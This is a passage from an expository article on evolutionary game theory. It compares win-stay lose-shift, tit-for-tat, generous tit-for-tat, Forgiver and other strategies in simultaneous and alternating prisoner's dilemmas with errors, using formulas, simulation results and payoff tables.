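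### How large a group does it take to displace AllD?

No lone newcomer does better than AllD among AllD players, but a group can, since its members also meet each other. The size of the group matters a great deal. The payoffs give the share of the population at which each strategy overtakes AllD:

- TFT needs a share of 2εc/[(b − c)u].
- WSLS needs a share of c/[(b − c)u²].

The last column of the next table gives the share that AllD needs to overtake WSLS, calculated from the second formula. All figures are for ε = 0.01.

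| b/c | TFT needed to overtake AllD | WSLS needed to overtake AllD | AllD needed to overtake WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.9% | 95% | 5% |
| 2.5 | 1.4% | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 26% | 74% |

TFT needs so few players because it loses almost nothing to AllD. WSLS cooperates with AllD every other round, which loses it c/2 a round compared with AllD, so it needs many WSLS partners to make up the loss.

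TFT can easily invade a population of AllD players, but it is hard for WSLS to do so. An established WSLS population is hard for other strategies to replace, provided that b/c is well above 2.

### A finite population with rare mutations

In a finite population, chance can carry a strategy past these thresholds. Imhof and colleagues calculated how often this happens among the four strategies. In their model, a player's fitness is a background value K plus its average payoff from games with everyone else. At each step, one player reproduces, with a probability proportional to fitness, and the offspring replaces a random member of the population. The offspring usually has the parent's strategy but occasionally mutates to another. Reproduction can be genetic or stand for imitation.

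If mutations are very rare, each new strategy either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. The population therefore spends almost all its time with everyone playing the same strategy. Imhof and colleagues count a strategy as selected if the share of time the population spends playing it approaches 100% as the population grows. Their results for the donation game with small error rates are below.

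| Strategies available | Selected |
|---|---|
| AllD, TFT | TFT |
| AllC, AllD, TFT | AllD |
| AllD, WSLS, with or without AllC | WSLS if b/c > 3 and selection is weak, AllD if b/c < 3 |
| AllC, AllD, TFT, WSLS | WSLS if b/c > 2, AllD if b/c < 2 |

When only TFT and AllD are present, TFT wins because it needs only a tiny share of the population to overtake AllD, while AllD would need nearly the whole population to overtake TFT. When AllC is also present, it can take over from TFT, and AllD can then take over from AllC. Neither chance vanishes as the population grows. But the chance that a single TFT player displaces AllD shrinks exponentially towards zero, because errors put that player at a small disadvantage. The population therefore keeps returning to AllD and stays there longest.

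Without TFT, WSLS has to displace AllD directly. The threshold of b/c = 3 is the ratio at which WSLS and AllD players earn the same when each makes up half the population. If errors are negligible, a WSLS player then averages (b − c − c/2)/2 and an AllD player averages b/4. The strategy that earns more at an even split needs less than half the population to out-earn the other.

This calculation is for weak selection, where K is large and payoffs make little difference to fitness. With strong selection, the threshold rises to about 3.6. Payoffs are lowest when nearly everyone plays AllD, so if K is small, a WSLS player's losses in such a population are large relative to its fitness. Those losses then matter more than equally large gains in a population where payoffs are higher.

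Adding TFT lowers the threshold to 2 at any strength of selection, even though TFT is never selected itself. This is because, at b/c = 2.5, WSLS would need 69% of the population to overtake AllD, but TFT needs only 1.4%. Once TFT has replaced AllD, WSLS can spread among the TFT players. If AllC replaces TFT first, WSLS can invade AllC instead, though AllD may do so before it. The population may cycle through these strategies several times before WSLS takes over, but AllD then needs a 31% share to overtake it. Because WSLS lasts much longer than AllD, the population spends most of its time in WSLS in the long run.

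The limiting shares that Imhof and colleagues calculated for a population of 10,000, with c = 1 and K = 10, show this clearly.

| b | AllC | AllD | TFT | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05% | 97.41% | 1.79% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 92.01% | 1.76% | 6.13% |
| 2.5 | 0.01% | 3.43% | 0.06% | 96.50% |
| 3 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100.00% |

At b = 2.5, WSLS makes up 96.5% of the population over time, even though this value of b is below the threshold WSLS would face without TFT. TFT speeds up the change from AllD to WSLS but is barely present afterwards, with a share of 0.06%.

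The proof also covers payoffs outside the donation game. If errors are rare, AllD is selected among the four when 2R < T + P. If 2R > T + P, WSLS is certain to be selected only if two TFT players earn more than two AllD players, which requires (T + R + P + S)/4 > P. This condition always holds in the donation game but not in every prisoner's dilemma. For example, with T = 3.4, R = 3, P = 2.5 and S = 0.5, two TFT players average 2.35 and two AllD players earn 2.5. TFT then cannot invade a population of AllD players, and either AllD or WSLS may be selected, depending on the exact payoffs and K.

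### The simulations that made WSLS famous

Nowak and Sigmund (1993) simulated evolution among a much wider range of strategies. Each strategy consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round, none of which could be exactly 0 or 1. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) reviewed the work and described how the simulations ran.

Nowak and Sigmund ran 40 simulations. Each began with a population that cooperated half the time after every outcome. About once every hundred generations, a few players with a randomly chosen new strategy joined. Each strategy's share of the population grew or shrank according to its payoff in the previous generation, and the program removed any strategy whose share fell below 0.1%.

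More than 80% of the runs ended with a strategy close to WSLS. Most of the others ended with a forgiving version of TFT. In the run that Brembs shows in detail, a strategy close to AllD took over after some early upheaval. Around generation 92,000, a strategy close to TFT replaced it and soon gave way to a more forgiving one. Still more forgiving strategies then drifted in, which let defectors return, most commonly Grim. TFT invaded again, and then a strategy close to WSLS replaced it and lasted until generation ten million.

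That final strategy cooperated with probability 0.999 after CC, 0.001 after CD, 0.007 after DC and 0.946 after DD. The first three probabilities are almost as close to WSLS as they could be, but after mutual defection the strategy defected again about one time in nineteen.

This makes sense if the payoffs are close to the boundary where AllD can invade WSLS. The next table uses Axelrod's payoffs, which lie exactly on that boundary. The AllD player cooperates by accident with probability 0.001.

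| Chance of cooperating after DD | Payoff against a copy | What AllD earns against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 (WSLS with ε = 0.001) | 2.9950 | 2.9985 |
| 0.995 | 2.9950 | 2.9945 |
| 0.946 (the winner of the run) | 2.9944 | 2.9440 |

Cooperating slightly less often after DD barely lowers the payoffs of two such players, because they rarely reach DD. An AllD player reaches it in about half of all rounds and relies on the other player to cooperate next, so its payoff falls much more. Brembs gives the strategy in the middle row as an example that AllD can't invade, though with Axelrod's payoffs it only just keeps AllD out.

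The winners were therefore strategies similar to WSLS, and WSLS itself might not have survived in their place. Sigmund (1998) summarized this line of work in *Complex Adaptive Systems and the Evolution of Reciprocation*, writing that long runs usually reach cooperation based on WSLS if P + T < 2R. He also stressed that the results depend heavily on history, and that a stern strategy such as TFT has to invade the defectors first.

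### Starting shares, cycles and chaos

Imhof and colleagues let the population evolve long enough for chance to erase any effect of its starting mixture. Chance plays no role in an infinitely large population, so the starting shares can affect the outcome permanently. You and colleagues studied this case with the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. They added a small rate of mutation among the four strategies (0.0001 in their main example) and set b = 1 and ε = 0.01. For each value of c, they tried about 20,000 starting mixtures.

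At c = 0.2, or b/c = 5, every population ended up either almost entirely AllD or almost entirely WSLS, depending on how it began. Populations could end up as AllD at every value of c, but as WSLS only below about c = 0.5, in line with the invasion condition.

When c was above about 0.4, some populations kept cycling from AllD to TFT to AllC and back, with only a few WSLS players. Over a full cycle, TFT's average share was close to c, and AllC and AllD split most of the rest equally.

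The balance between AllC and AllD explains TFT's average share. Suppose a fraction z of the population plays TFT. Each extra act of cooperation costs c and, if the other player uses TFT, raises the expected benefit in the next round by bu. AllC and AllD therefore do equally well when zbu = c, which gives z = c/(bu). AllC gains on AllD when TFT's share is above this value, and AllD gains on AllC when it is below. The shares repeatedly overshoot this balance.

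At c = 0.46, all three outcomes were possible. When the population started with few WSLS players, the boundaries between the mixtures leading to each outcome were so intricate that a slight change in the mixture could change the result. Larger initial shares of WSLS made the boundaries simpler. A cost of 0.46 corresponds to b/c = 2.17, where WSLS is stable once it is common and Imhof and colleagues' criterion favors it, but an infinite population may still never adopt it.

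The cycles could also be unpredictable. At c = 0.475, there were two different regular cycles, and the starting shares determined which one the population followed. As c fell, one of them doubled its period repeatedly until the motion became chaotic, with chaos fully developed at c = 0.453. The equations contain no randomness, but two populations that start with almost the same shares eventually behave very differently. Such a model needs at least four strategies to produce chaos, because chaos in continuous time requires at least three independent quantities, and four shares that add up to 1 provide exactly three.

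WSLS and mutation both matter here, although both are rare during the cycles. When both are absent, running time backwards in the equations for AllC, AllD and TFT has the same effect as swapping AllC and AllD, so selection among those three alone has no overall direction.

The chaos occurs only in a narrow range of costs. You et al. found that the position of this range varies roughly as the mutation rate to the power 0.1, so mutations ten times rarer would move it to costs only about a fifth lower. Because this dependence is weak, even very rare mutations can't safely be ignored.

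Brembs describes similar behavior in an earlier model by Nowak and Sigmund, which included all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies. At certain mutation rates, the frequencies of most strategies oscillated violently. Whenever TFT became common, WSLS and a more generous relative of TFT displaced it. A rule that cooperates only after mutual defection then invaded, followed by AllD and Grim, and then TFT again. High error rates ended the oscillations and left the defectors dominant.

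Finite populations can cycle even where the equations predict a steady mixture. Bladon and colleagues showed that the random order of births and deaths keeps pushing a population of AllC, AllD and TFT players away from its steady mixture. If the population would otherwise spiral back, these pushes can add up to sustained swings between cooperation and defection. The researchers also extended the analysis to include WSLS and errors.

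### Adding more strategies

A result about four strategies could depend on which other strategies were left out. Baek and colleagues tested this with larger sets of strategies, in populations of 100 players with a 1% error rate and rare mutations.

The study's smallest set of strategies contained AllC, AllD, TFT and anti-TFT, which does the opposite of the other player's last move. The population again cycled from AllD to TFT to AllC and back to AllD. AllD was the most common strategy, accounting for 61.9% of the time in the main example. A single TFT player had a 1.3% chance of taking over a population of AllD players, compared with 1% for a mutant whose strategy made no difference to its fitness.

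With all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, the outcome depended on the cost of cooperation.

| Cost of cooperation | Share of WSLS | Share of AllD |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 26.0% | 10.9% |
| High | 7.8% | 26.6% |

WSLS was the most common strategy when the cost of cooperation was low, but its lead was much smaller than in Imhof and colleagues' results. Much of the difference comes from the small population and moderate selection. When Baek and colleagues made selection a hundred times stronger, WSLS's share rose to nearly 100% at low costs.

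In the limit of very weak selection, WSLS was the most common of the sixteen strategies if c/b was below 151/329 (about 0.46), or equivalently if b/c was above about 2.18. The change from AllD to WSLS therefore occurs at nearly the same ratio in two quite different calculations, one with four strategies in a very large population and one with sixteen under weak selection.

Strategies can also include probabilities between 0 and 1, as in the 1993 simulations. One might expect this to help cooperation, because a player can then follow WSLS but cooperate after DD only with some probability x. When errors are very rare, an AllD player gets such a player to cooperate in a fraction x/(1 + x) of rounds. AllD therefore can't invade if

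x < b/c − 1.

At b/c = 1.5, for example, this WSLS variant keeps AllD out if x is below one half. AllC can't invade it either.

However, a mutant with a slightly higher x can spread, because two players with a higher x return to cooperation sooner after a mistake. The next mutant can have a higher x still, and eventually AllD can invade. Baek and colleagues found that, as a result, variants of WSLS did best only when c/b was below about 0.45, nearly the same limit as for the exact rule.

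Random strategies reduced cooperation even when cooperators gave up little payoff. In a population of exact WSLS players, the other fifteen deterministic strategies are at a strong disadvantage. Mutants that differ slightly from WSLS lose very little, so they can take over by chance. Some of them are easier for AllD to invade, and many need more rounds to recover from a mistake.

For intermediate costs, weak selection favored an unexpected strategy, which cooperates only after it has cooperated and the other player has defected. Against almost any random mutant, it earns the same as AllD would. When two players both use it, though, a single mistake can lead to long periods in which one of them cooperates. AllD could easily invade this strategy, but exact AllD almost never appears if mutants are drawn at random from a continuous range of strategies.

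Which mutants appear can therefore matter as much as the payoffs. In their main simulations, Baek and colleagues drew each mutant's cooperation probabilities uniformly from 0 to 1, so few mutants were close to WSLS or TFT. When they instead drew most probabilities near 0 or 1 and lowered the error rate to 0.01%, cooperation at intermediate costs increased considerably.

### If players have to guess each other's strategies

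In all of these models, a player who copies another copies the whole strategy, though a real observer would see only the other player's moves. Kim and colleagues asked what would happen if newcomers watched the residents, worked out which of the sixteen deterministic strategies they might be using, and chose the best reply.

If newcomers can identify the residents' strategy, three of the sixteen strategies can be best replies to themselves. AllD always is, so a population of AllD players stays as it is. Grim is a best reply to itself if b/c < 3, and WSLS is if b/c > 2.

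The result changes if newcomers watch too briefly to see how the residents respond to mistakes. Newcomers who see almost nothing but defection can't tell whether the residents are playing AllD, Grim, or a rule that defects after matching moves and cooperates after differing ones. If they consider all three equally likely, their best choice is WSLS when c/b is below 16/33 (b/c above about 2.06). WSLS players would then replace AllD players without help from TFT.

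This depends heavily on the third possibility. WSLS would lose c/2 a round against AllD, but it could exploit the third rule in nearly every round and earn b. Newcomers who thought that rule unlikely would have less reason to play WSLS. At b/c = 5, newcomers who had ruled out Grim would have to give the third rule a probability above 23% for WSLS to be the better choice. Most people who saw a group of constant defectors would surely give it a lower probability.

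The same uncertainty can also undermine WSLS. Newcomers who see almost nothing but cooperation can't tell WSLS from AllC, or from a rule that defects only after mutual defection. If they consider all three equally likely, WSLS is their best choice only when b/c is above 4.5. Below that ratio, they do better with a rule that cooperates only after mutual defection.

Kim and colleagues' best replies therefore imply another cycle when b/c is between about 2.06 and 4.5. WSLS replaces AllD, the rule that cooperates only after mutual defection replaces WSLS, and AllD then replaces that rule. WSLS is secure only above 4.5, more than twice the ratio it needs when everyone knows the residents' strategy.

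### Larger populations and more frequent mutations

The results depend on mutation rate and population size, but most of the calculations above assume that mutations are rare, and many simulations use only about a hundred players. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) found that more frequent mutations can increase cooperation in the donation game. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) extended this from one or two hundred players to as many as 100,000.

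In Nowak's basic model, each player picks a random partner for an infinitely repeated game. Then, with a small probability, the player switches to a random new strategy. Otherwise, the player compares payoffs with another player and is more likely to copy that player's strategy if it earned more. New strategies can use any probabilities of cooperating between 0.0001 and 0.9999, but two thirds of the probabilities are at either end of this range.

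With 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.01%, payoffs stayed low in many donation games. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff throughout the range of prisoner's dilemmas that Nowak tested. In most of these games that meant full cooperation, but in those where 2R > T + S did not hold, players alternated between CD and DC. In further runs with 1,000 and 10,000 players, cooperation was high in donation games with c/b up to 0.997 (b/c = 1.003), far below the b/c ratio of 2 that exact WSLS needs to resist AllD.

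Frequent mutations help cooperation in two ways. They shorten the wait for the few TFT-like players needed to start cooperation in a population of defectors. In a large population, they also maintain a mixture of strategies, which slows the drift towards AllC. This drift usually ends cooperation because it lets defectors in. With 100 players, however, more frequent mutations made periods of cooperation shorter.

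With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population cooperated nearly all the time at mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%. Above 5%, new strategies arrived faster than selection could remove the bad ones, and cooperation was only partial.

Nowak repeated the runs with 1,000 players and a 1% mutation rate, but allowed only the sixteen memory-one strategies whose probabilities are all 0.0001 or 0.9999. These are the deterministic rules with an error rate of 0.01%, and they include AllC, AllD, TFT and WSLS. None of the prisoner's dilemmas reached the maximum payoff with these strategies, but every game did when the same kind of rules could depend on the last two rounds.

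## Does win-stay lose-shift still recover if players take turns or misread moves?

Two WSLS players recover from misread moves just as they do from slips, but they don't recover if they take turns. So far, both players have moved at the same time and seen each other's moves correctly, but many exchanges of help don't work like this. A vampire bat that has fed well may share blood with a hungry one, which can only return the favor on another night. People also misjudge what others have done.

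### One mistake when players take turns

In the alternating game, player 1 moves, player 2 sees that move and responds, and so on. Each move has its own payoff, which requires T − R = P − S, as Boerlijst and colleagues note. The donation game meets this condition, but Axelrod's payoffs don't.

The strategies' rules stay the same, but the "last round" is now different for each player. The player about to move looks at the other player's move from one turn ago and its own from two turns ago. A WSLS player cooperates if these two moves match.

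Some researchers, including Axelrod, argued that the two games were mathematically equivalent. In *Optimality Under Noise*, Neill (2001) traced the effects of single mistakes and showed that the games can go very differently. In the table, player 2 defects by mistake on turn 2.

| Turn | Who moves | WSLS and WSLS | TFT and TFT | TFT (player 1) and WSLS (player 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | C | C | C |
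| 2 | Player 2 | D* | D* | D* |
| 3 | Player 1 | D | D | D |
| 4 | Player 2 | C | D | C |
| 5 | Player 1 | D | D | C |
| 6 | Player 2 | D | D | C |
| 7 | Player 1 | C | D | C |
| 8 | Player 2 | D | D | C |

When players take turns, a single mistake makes two WSLS players repeat the sequence D, D, C until someone makes another mistake. Two TFT players defect on every turn, whereas in the simultaneous game they would alternate in defecting. TFT and WSLS return to cooperation after one retaliation, though they can't recover together in the simultaneous game.

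In the simultaneous game, two WSLS players recover because both respond to the same round of mutual defection. In the alternating game, only player 2 responds when the last two moves are both defections. Player 2 cooperates on turn 4, but player 1 then defects because that move doesn't match its own defection on turn 3.

TFT and WSLS recover for a related reason. The TFT player has just copied the WSLS player's last move, so the two moves that the WSLS player compares match unless the TFT player slipped. When they match, the WSLS player intends to cooperate.

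### The payoffs that change

When two WSLS players take turns without errors, each pair of consecutive moves determines the next pair: CC leads to CC, CD to DD, DD to DC and DC to CD. Each pair follows from exactly one pair, as in the simultaneous game between two TFT players, so at any error rate above 0 each makes up a quarter of the pairs in the long run. Both players therefore cooperate half the time and earn (b − c)/2.

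When TFT meets WSLS, the WSLS player's move depends on two possible slips and the TFT player's on three, so they cooperate at rates of (1 + u²)/2 and (1 + u³)/2, respectively. Only three of the sixteen long-run payoffs differ from those in the simultaneous donation game. The last two columns use b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.05.

| Player and opponent | Simultaneous | Alternating | Simultaneous, example | Alternating, example |
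|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS against WSLS | (b − c)(1 + u³)/2 | (b − c)/2 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| TFT against WSLS | (b − c)/2 | [b(1 + u²) − c(1 + u³)]/2 | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| WSLS against TFT | (b − c)/2 | [b(1 + u³) − c(1 + u²)]/2 | 1.00 | 1.69 |

The nine payoffs among AllC, AllD and TFT stay the same. This agrees with a general result in *The alternating prisoner's dilemma* (Sigmund and Nowak, 1994) for strategies that respond only to the other player's last move. WSLS still cooperates half the time against AllC and AllD, so those four payoffs don't change either.

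WSLS can no longer resist invasion by AllD, however large b/c is. Against WSLS, AllD earns b/2 − cε, which is more than the (b − c)/2 that WSLS players earn against each other at every error rate below one half. TFT and WSLS can each invade the other because, when errors are rare, each earns more against the other than against its own copies.

### Forgiver

In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) compared all 26 deterministic strategies that need at most two internal states. They named one of them Forgiver. It answers a defection with one defection, then cooperates again whatever the other player has done. Its moves after CC, CD, DC and DD are C, D, C and C. Others call this rule Firm but Fair.

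Forgiver succeeds in almost the opposite settings from WSLS. In Neill's traces, two Forgiver players recover when they take turns, but in the simultaneous game they alternate between CD and DC, as TFT players do.

The table gives total payoffs for matches in which each player makes 100 moves, with b = 3, c = 1 and a 5% error rate. If both players always cooperated without errors, each would earn 200.

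| Player | AllC | AllD | TFT | WSLS | Forgiver | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 190.0 | −80.0 | 176.6 | 67.3 | 177.2 | −28.8 |
| AllD | 280.0 | 10.0 | 24.8 | 144.9 | 148.4 | 11.5 |
| TFT | 194.5 | 5.1 | 104.5 | 176.7 | 178.1 | 24.5 |
| WSLS | 230.9 | −35.0 | 162.3 | 106.5 | 169.1 | −12.0 |
| Forgiver | 194.3 | −36.1 | 163.5 | 166.9 | 174.8 | −12.7 |
| Grim | 262.9 | 9.5 | 40.5 | 148.8 | 152.0 | 28.1 |

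Two Forgiver players earn far more than two TFT or two WSLS players. The TFT and WSLS players start by cooperating, which raises their totals only slightly above the long-run value of 100.

These figures assume that players don't notice their own mistakes. If a Forgiver player defects by accident, it sees the other player's retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates too. One mistake therefore leads to three defections in total, compared with two if players notice their own mistakes. The same assumption lowers the payoffs of TFT and WSLS against each other, which would otherwise be about 185 and 169.

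Zagorsky and colleagues then let the strategies compete under the replicator equation from 10,000 random starting mixtures. Most populations ended up as AllD, as Grim, or as a mixture that included Forgiver.

| b (with c = 1) | AllD | Grim | Mixture with Forgiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 3 | 5% | 18% | 77% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 90% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 93% |

At b = 3, Forgiver made up 82.6% of the mixture, TFT 4.1% and WSLS 0.4%. The rest were AllC and three strategies that soon behave like it. Forgiver can't keep these strategies out entirely. In the payoff table, for example, AllC and TFT earn more against Forgiver than Forgiver earns against itself. WSLS survives by exploiting the unconditional cooperators.

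In an endless match, AllD can't invade Forgiver if b/c is greater than (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.05, this threshold is about 2.28, close to the 2.23 that WSLS needs in the simultaneous game. Taking turns therefore doesn't make cooperation much harder to defend against AllD, but it requires Forgiver instead of WSLS.

### Why stable cooperation requires chance

Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, identified every memory-one strategy that sustains full cooperation in equilibrium, ignoring the effects of errors. Their proof relies on a simplification that holds only when players take turns. Against any memory-one opponent, at least one of AllC, AllD, TFT and anti-TFT earns the highest possible payoff, so it is enough to check that none of these four does better than the strategy in question.

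Without errors, the same memory-one strategies sustain cooperation in the simultaneous and alternating games. TFT is one of them, and so are WSLS and Forgiver if b is at least 2c. With errors, none of these three sustains cooperation in the alternating game. To do so, a strategy must meet three conditions, and the error rate must be below (1 − c/b)/2.

- It always intends to cooperate if the other player has just cooperated.
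- After CD, it cooperates with a probability of at most 1 − c/(ub).
- After DD, it cooperates with one particular probability, which depends on b, c, ε and the probability chosen after CD.

The last condition explains why a deterministic strategy can't work. Suppose player 2 uses a suitable strategy but has just defected by mistake, and errors are rare. If player 1 cooperates anyway, cooperation resumes at once. If player 1 defects, it saves c, and player 2 then cooperates with some probability q. If player 2 defects instead, player 1 has missed a round of cooperation worth b − c. Retaliating and forgiving are equally good when

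qc = (1 − q)(b − c), or q = 1 − c/b.

If q is higher than this, retaliating earns more and TFT can do better than the strategy itself, while if q is lower, forgiving earns more and AllC can do better. A deterministic strategy has a q of either 0 or 1, so either TFT or AllC always has an advantage.

At b/c = 3 and ε = 0.02, the exact formula gives a cooperation probability of about 65% after both players defect (DD). In simulations with these values, the cooperative strategies that evolved cooperated roughly two thirds of the time after DD, and nearly always after the other player had cooperated.

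The balance that makes these strategies equilibria also lets AllC and TFT players earn exactly as much among them as the residents do, so either can spread by chance. None of the strategies is evolutionarily stable, whereas WSLS is evolutionarily stable in the simultaneous game if b/c is large enough and errors are rare.

Cooperation often evolves only slightly less when players take turns than when they move simultaneously. Park and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players under both versions of the game. Without errors, cooperation rates were almost identical. With a 2% error rate, they were consistently lower when players took turns, mainly at intermediate values of b/c. In both games, cooperation evolved when benefits were large and errors rare, and it failed when benefits were small and errors frequent. Even a stable strategy eventually disappears by chance in a finite population,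 so the overall level of cooperation also depends on how quickly cooperative strategies return.

In the simulations of games with turns, cooperation did best when players strictly alternated. When chance decided who moved next, so that one player could move several times in a row, cooperative strategies didn't last as long.

A longer memory may reduce the difference between the simultaneous and alternating games. Sigmund and Nowak found that WSLS strategies can succeed in the alternating game only if they remember more past moves. Neill found a family of such strategies, called Firm Pavlov, that cooperate with their copies, exploit AllC and resist AllD. Park and colleagues found hardly any difference in cooperation rates between the two games when players used deterministic strategies that remembered two rounds, although AllD was the only one that was evolutionarily stable over a wide range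 of conditions in the alternating game. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, conjecture that the evolutionary dynamics of the two games become more alike as memory grows, because the other player's latest move is then a smaller part of what each player knows.

### Misread moves

Now suppose players move simultaneously again and carry out every move correctly, but each misreads the other's last move with probability ε. Neither knows when this has happened.

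Misreading a move reverses a TFT player's next move, just as an implementation error would. It also reverses a WSLS player's next move, because the player mistakes a match for a mismatch or vice versa. Misreading therefore has the same long-run effect on these two strategies as an equal rate of implementation errors.

If one of two cooperating WSLS players misreads a cooperation as a defection, that player defects in the next round. Both players defect in the round after that, and then both return to cooperation. The players remember the misread round differently, but this doesn't matter for long because neither looks further back than the last round.

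AllC and AllD ignore the other player's moves, so misreading doesn't change their own moves. If misreading is the only kind of error, the four payoffs in games involving only TFT and WSLS are the same as before, but the other twelve change. The examples use Axelrod's payoffs.

| Player | Opponent | Payoff with misreading only | 1% misreading | 1% implementation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | AllC | R | 3 | 2.990 |
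| AllC | AllD | S | 0 | 0.040 |
| AllC | TFT | (1 − ε)R + εS | 2.970 | 2.960 |
| AllC | WSLS | (R + S)/2 | 1.5 | 1.515 |
| AllD | AllC | T | 5 | 4.940 |
| AllD | AllD | P | 1 | 1.030 |
| AllD | TFT | (1 − ε)P + εT | 1.040 | 1.069 |
| AllD | WSLS | (T + P)/2 | 3 | 2.985 |
| TFT | AllC | (1 − ε)R + εT | 3.020 | 3.009 |
| TFT | AllD | (1 − ε)P + εS | 0.990 | 1.020 |
| WSLS | AllC | (R + T)/2 | 4 | 3.965 |
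| WSLS | AllD | (S + P)/2 | 0.5 | 0.535 |

The changes are small, but they make it slightly harder for WSLS to resist AllD, because AllD players no longer cooperate by accident. In the donation game, WSLS now needs b/c above 1 + 1/u³ instead of 1 + 1/u². The threshold rises from 2.04 to 2.06 at ε = 0.01, and from 2.56 to 2.95 at ε = 0.1.

If players make both kinds of error, a misreading and a slip can cancel out. With a slip rate of ε and a misreading rate of δ, a TFT or WSLS player's next move is reversed with probability ε + δ − 2εδ, or 1.98% if both rates are 1%.

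Ioannou (2014), in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, added a third kind of error, in which players misremember their own last move. This affects WSLS but not TFT, which doesn't depend on the player's own last move. If each of the three errors has a 1% chance, a WSLS player's next move is reversed about 2.9% of the time.

Ioannou compared AllC, AllD and WSLS using Axelrod's payoffs and found that AllD did best against all three when errors were rare. The study's other finding, that WSLS did best against all three at intermediate error rates, can't be right, because whichever strategy defects most against AllC earns most. WSLS defects against AllC half the time. AllD defects more often than that if ε is below one half, and AllC does if ε is above one half. The mistake appears to come from a formula for WSLS that leaves out the case in which all three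 errors happen at once. This omission makes almost no difference when errors are rare, but when they are common it makes WSLS seem less cooperative than it is.

### When payoffs give the moves away

A player who knows its own payoff can usually work out the other's move, since R, S, T and P are all different. A WSLS player who goes by its payoff would then never misread a move. Models of private observation errors avoid this by making the payoff depend on what the player observed. In *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (Mamiya and Ichinose, 2019), a player who cooperates but misreads the other's cooperation as defection earns S instead of R.

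Misreading changes the average payoff for each outcome as well as the players' later moves. With Axelrod's payoffs and a 1% misreading rate, mutual cooperation earns 2.97 on average instead of 3, and mutual defection 1.04 instead of 1. If the two players misread moves independently, two WSLS players earn about 2.92 a round instead of 2.95. Two TFT players still earn 2.25, because the four average payoffs still add up to 9.

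Economists call this setting private monitoring. The economist Yuval Heller describes a series of results since 1997 showing that players can still achieve efficient outcomes. Many of them use "belief-free" equilibria, in which a player's strategy remains a best reply whatever the other player has observed, so neither has to guess what the other believes.

Romero's equilibria use deterministic strategies. Romero allowed strategies with any finite number of states and found that, when misreading is rare, players can sustain cooperation only if they recover quickly enough to cooperate almost all the time, as two win-stay lose-shift players do.

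In the laboratory, though, people who may misread moves seem to prefer something closer to TFT. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2016), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, estimated that a significant share of their subjects used generous TFT, which sometimes cooperates after a defection. The equilibrium version of this strategy requires players to retaliate more often when their information is less accurate, but the subjects didn't.

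## Can a more forgiving tit-for-tat do as well?

Generous TFT, which many of those subjects seemed to use, can correct mistakes as well as WSLS if it forgives often enough. It plays like TFT, except that it intends to cooperate with probability q after the other player defects. It is the same as TFT when q = 0 and AllC when q = 1. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that some unconditional generosity can repair the damage that errors do to TFT's payoffs without inviting exploitation.

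### What a mistake costs two generous players

When one of two cooperating generous TFT players defects by mistake, the other forgives with probability q and otherwise defects in the next round. The first player then forgives that defection with the same probability. Since each defection leads to another with probability 1 − q, one mistake produces 1/q defections on average, including the mistake itself. When errors are rare, each player therefore defects in about ε/q of rounds, compared with 3ε for two WSLS players.

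For the exact rate, call the share of rounds in which each player defects d. After a cooperation, a player defects with probability ε. After a defection, it defects with probability 1 − ε − uq. This gives d = ε(1 − d) + (1 − ε − uq)d, so

d = ε/(2ε + uq).

In the donation game, the strategy that defects less against a copy of itself earns more. Generous TFT therefore does better than WSLS if q exceeds about 1/3. The exact cooperation rate for WSLS, (1 + u³)/2, gives a threshold of u²/(1 + u + u²), or 0.327 at ε = 0.01.

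With Axelrod's payoffs, the dividing value of q is only about 1/5. Two WSLS players together lose 5 points per slip, mostly in the round when both defect. Two generous TFT players defect only one at a time, and the pair loses 1 point each time, so they lose 1/q points on average per slip. For other payoffs, the dividing value when errors are rare is (2R − T − S)/(4R − T − S − 2P).

The table shows each strategy against its copy at ε = 0.01.

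| Strategy | Rounds in which a player defects | Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | Axelrod's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 50% | 1.000 | 2.250 |
| Generous TFT, q = 1/10 | 8.47% | 1.831 | 2.908 |
| Generous TFT, q = 1/5 | 4.63% | 1.907 | 2.952 |
| Generous TFT, q = 1/3 | 2.88% | 1.942 | 2.970 |
| Generous TFT, q = 1/2 | 1.96% | 1.961 | 2.980 |
| WSLS | 2.94% | 1.941 | 2.951 |

Imhof and colleagues write that generous TFT can correct mistakes "although not as efficiently as WSLS". If efficiency means payoff, this is true at only one of the three values of q they tested, 1/10. At 1/3 the two strategies are almost equal, and at 1/2 generous TFT is better. The remark makes more sense if efficiency means speed. Without further errors, WSLS always recovers after two disrupted rounds, while generous TFT takes 1/q rounds on average. At q = 1/3, its disruption lasts more than five rounds about 13%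 of the time.

Misreading harms generous TFT less than slips do, because a player who mistakes a cooperation for a defection may forgive it anyway. If misreading is the only kind of error, each generous TFT player defects in about ε(1 − q)/q of rounds. WSLS players still defect in about 3ε of rounds, so the dividing value of q in the donation game falls to 1/4.

### How generous can a player afford to be?

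Each time the other player cooperates with a generous TFT player, it loses c and raises its expected benefit in the next round by bu(1 − q). Cooperating is worthwhile only if

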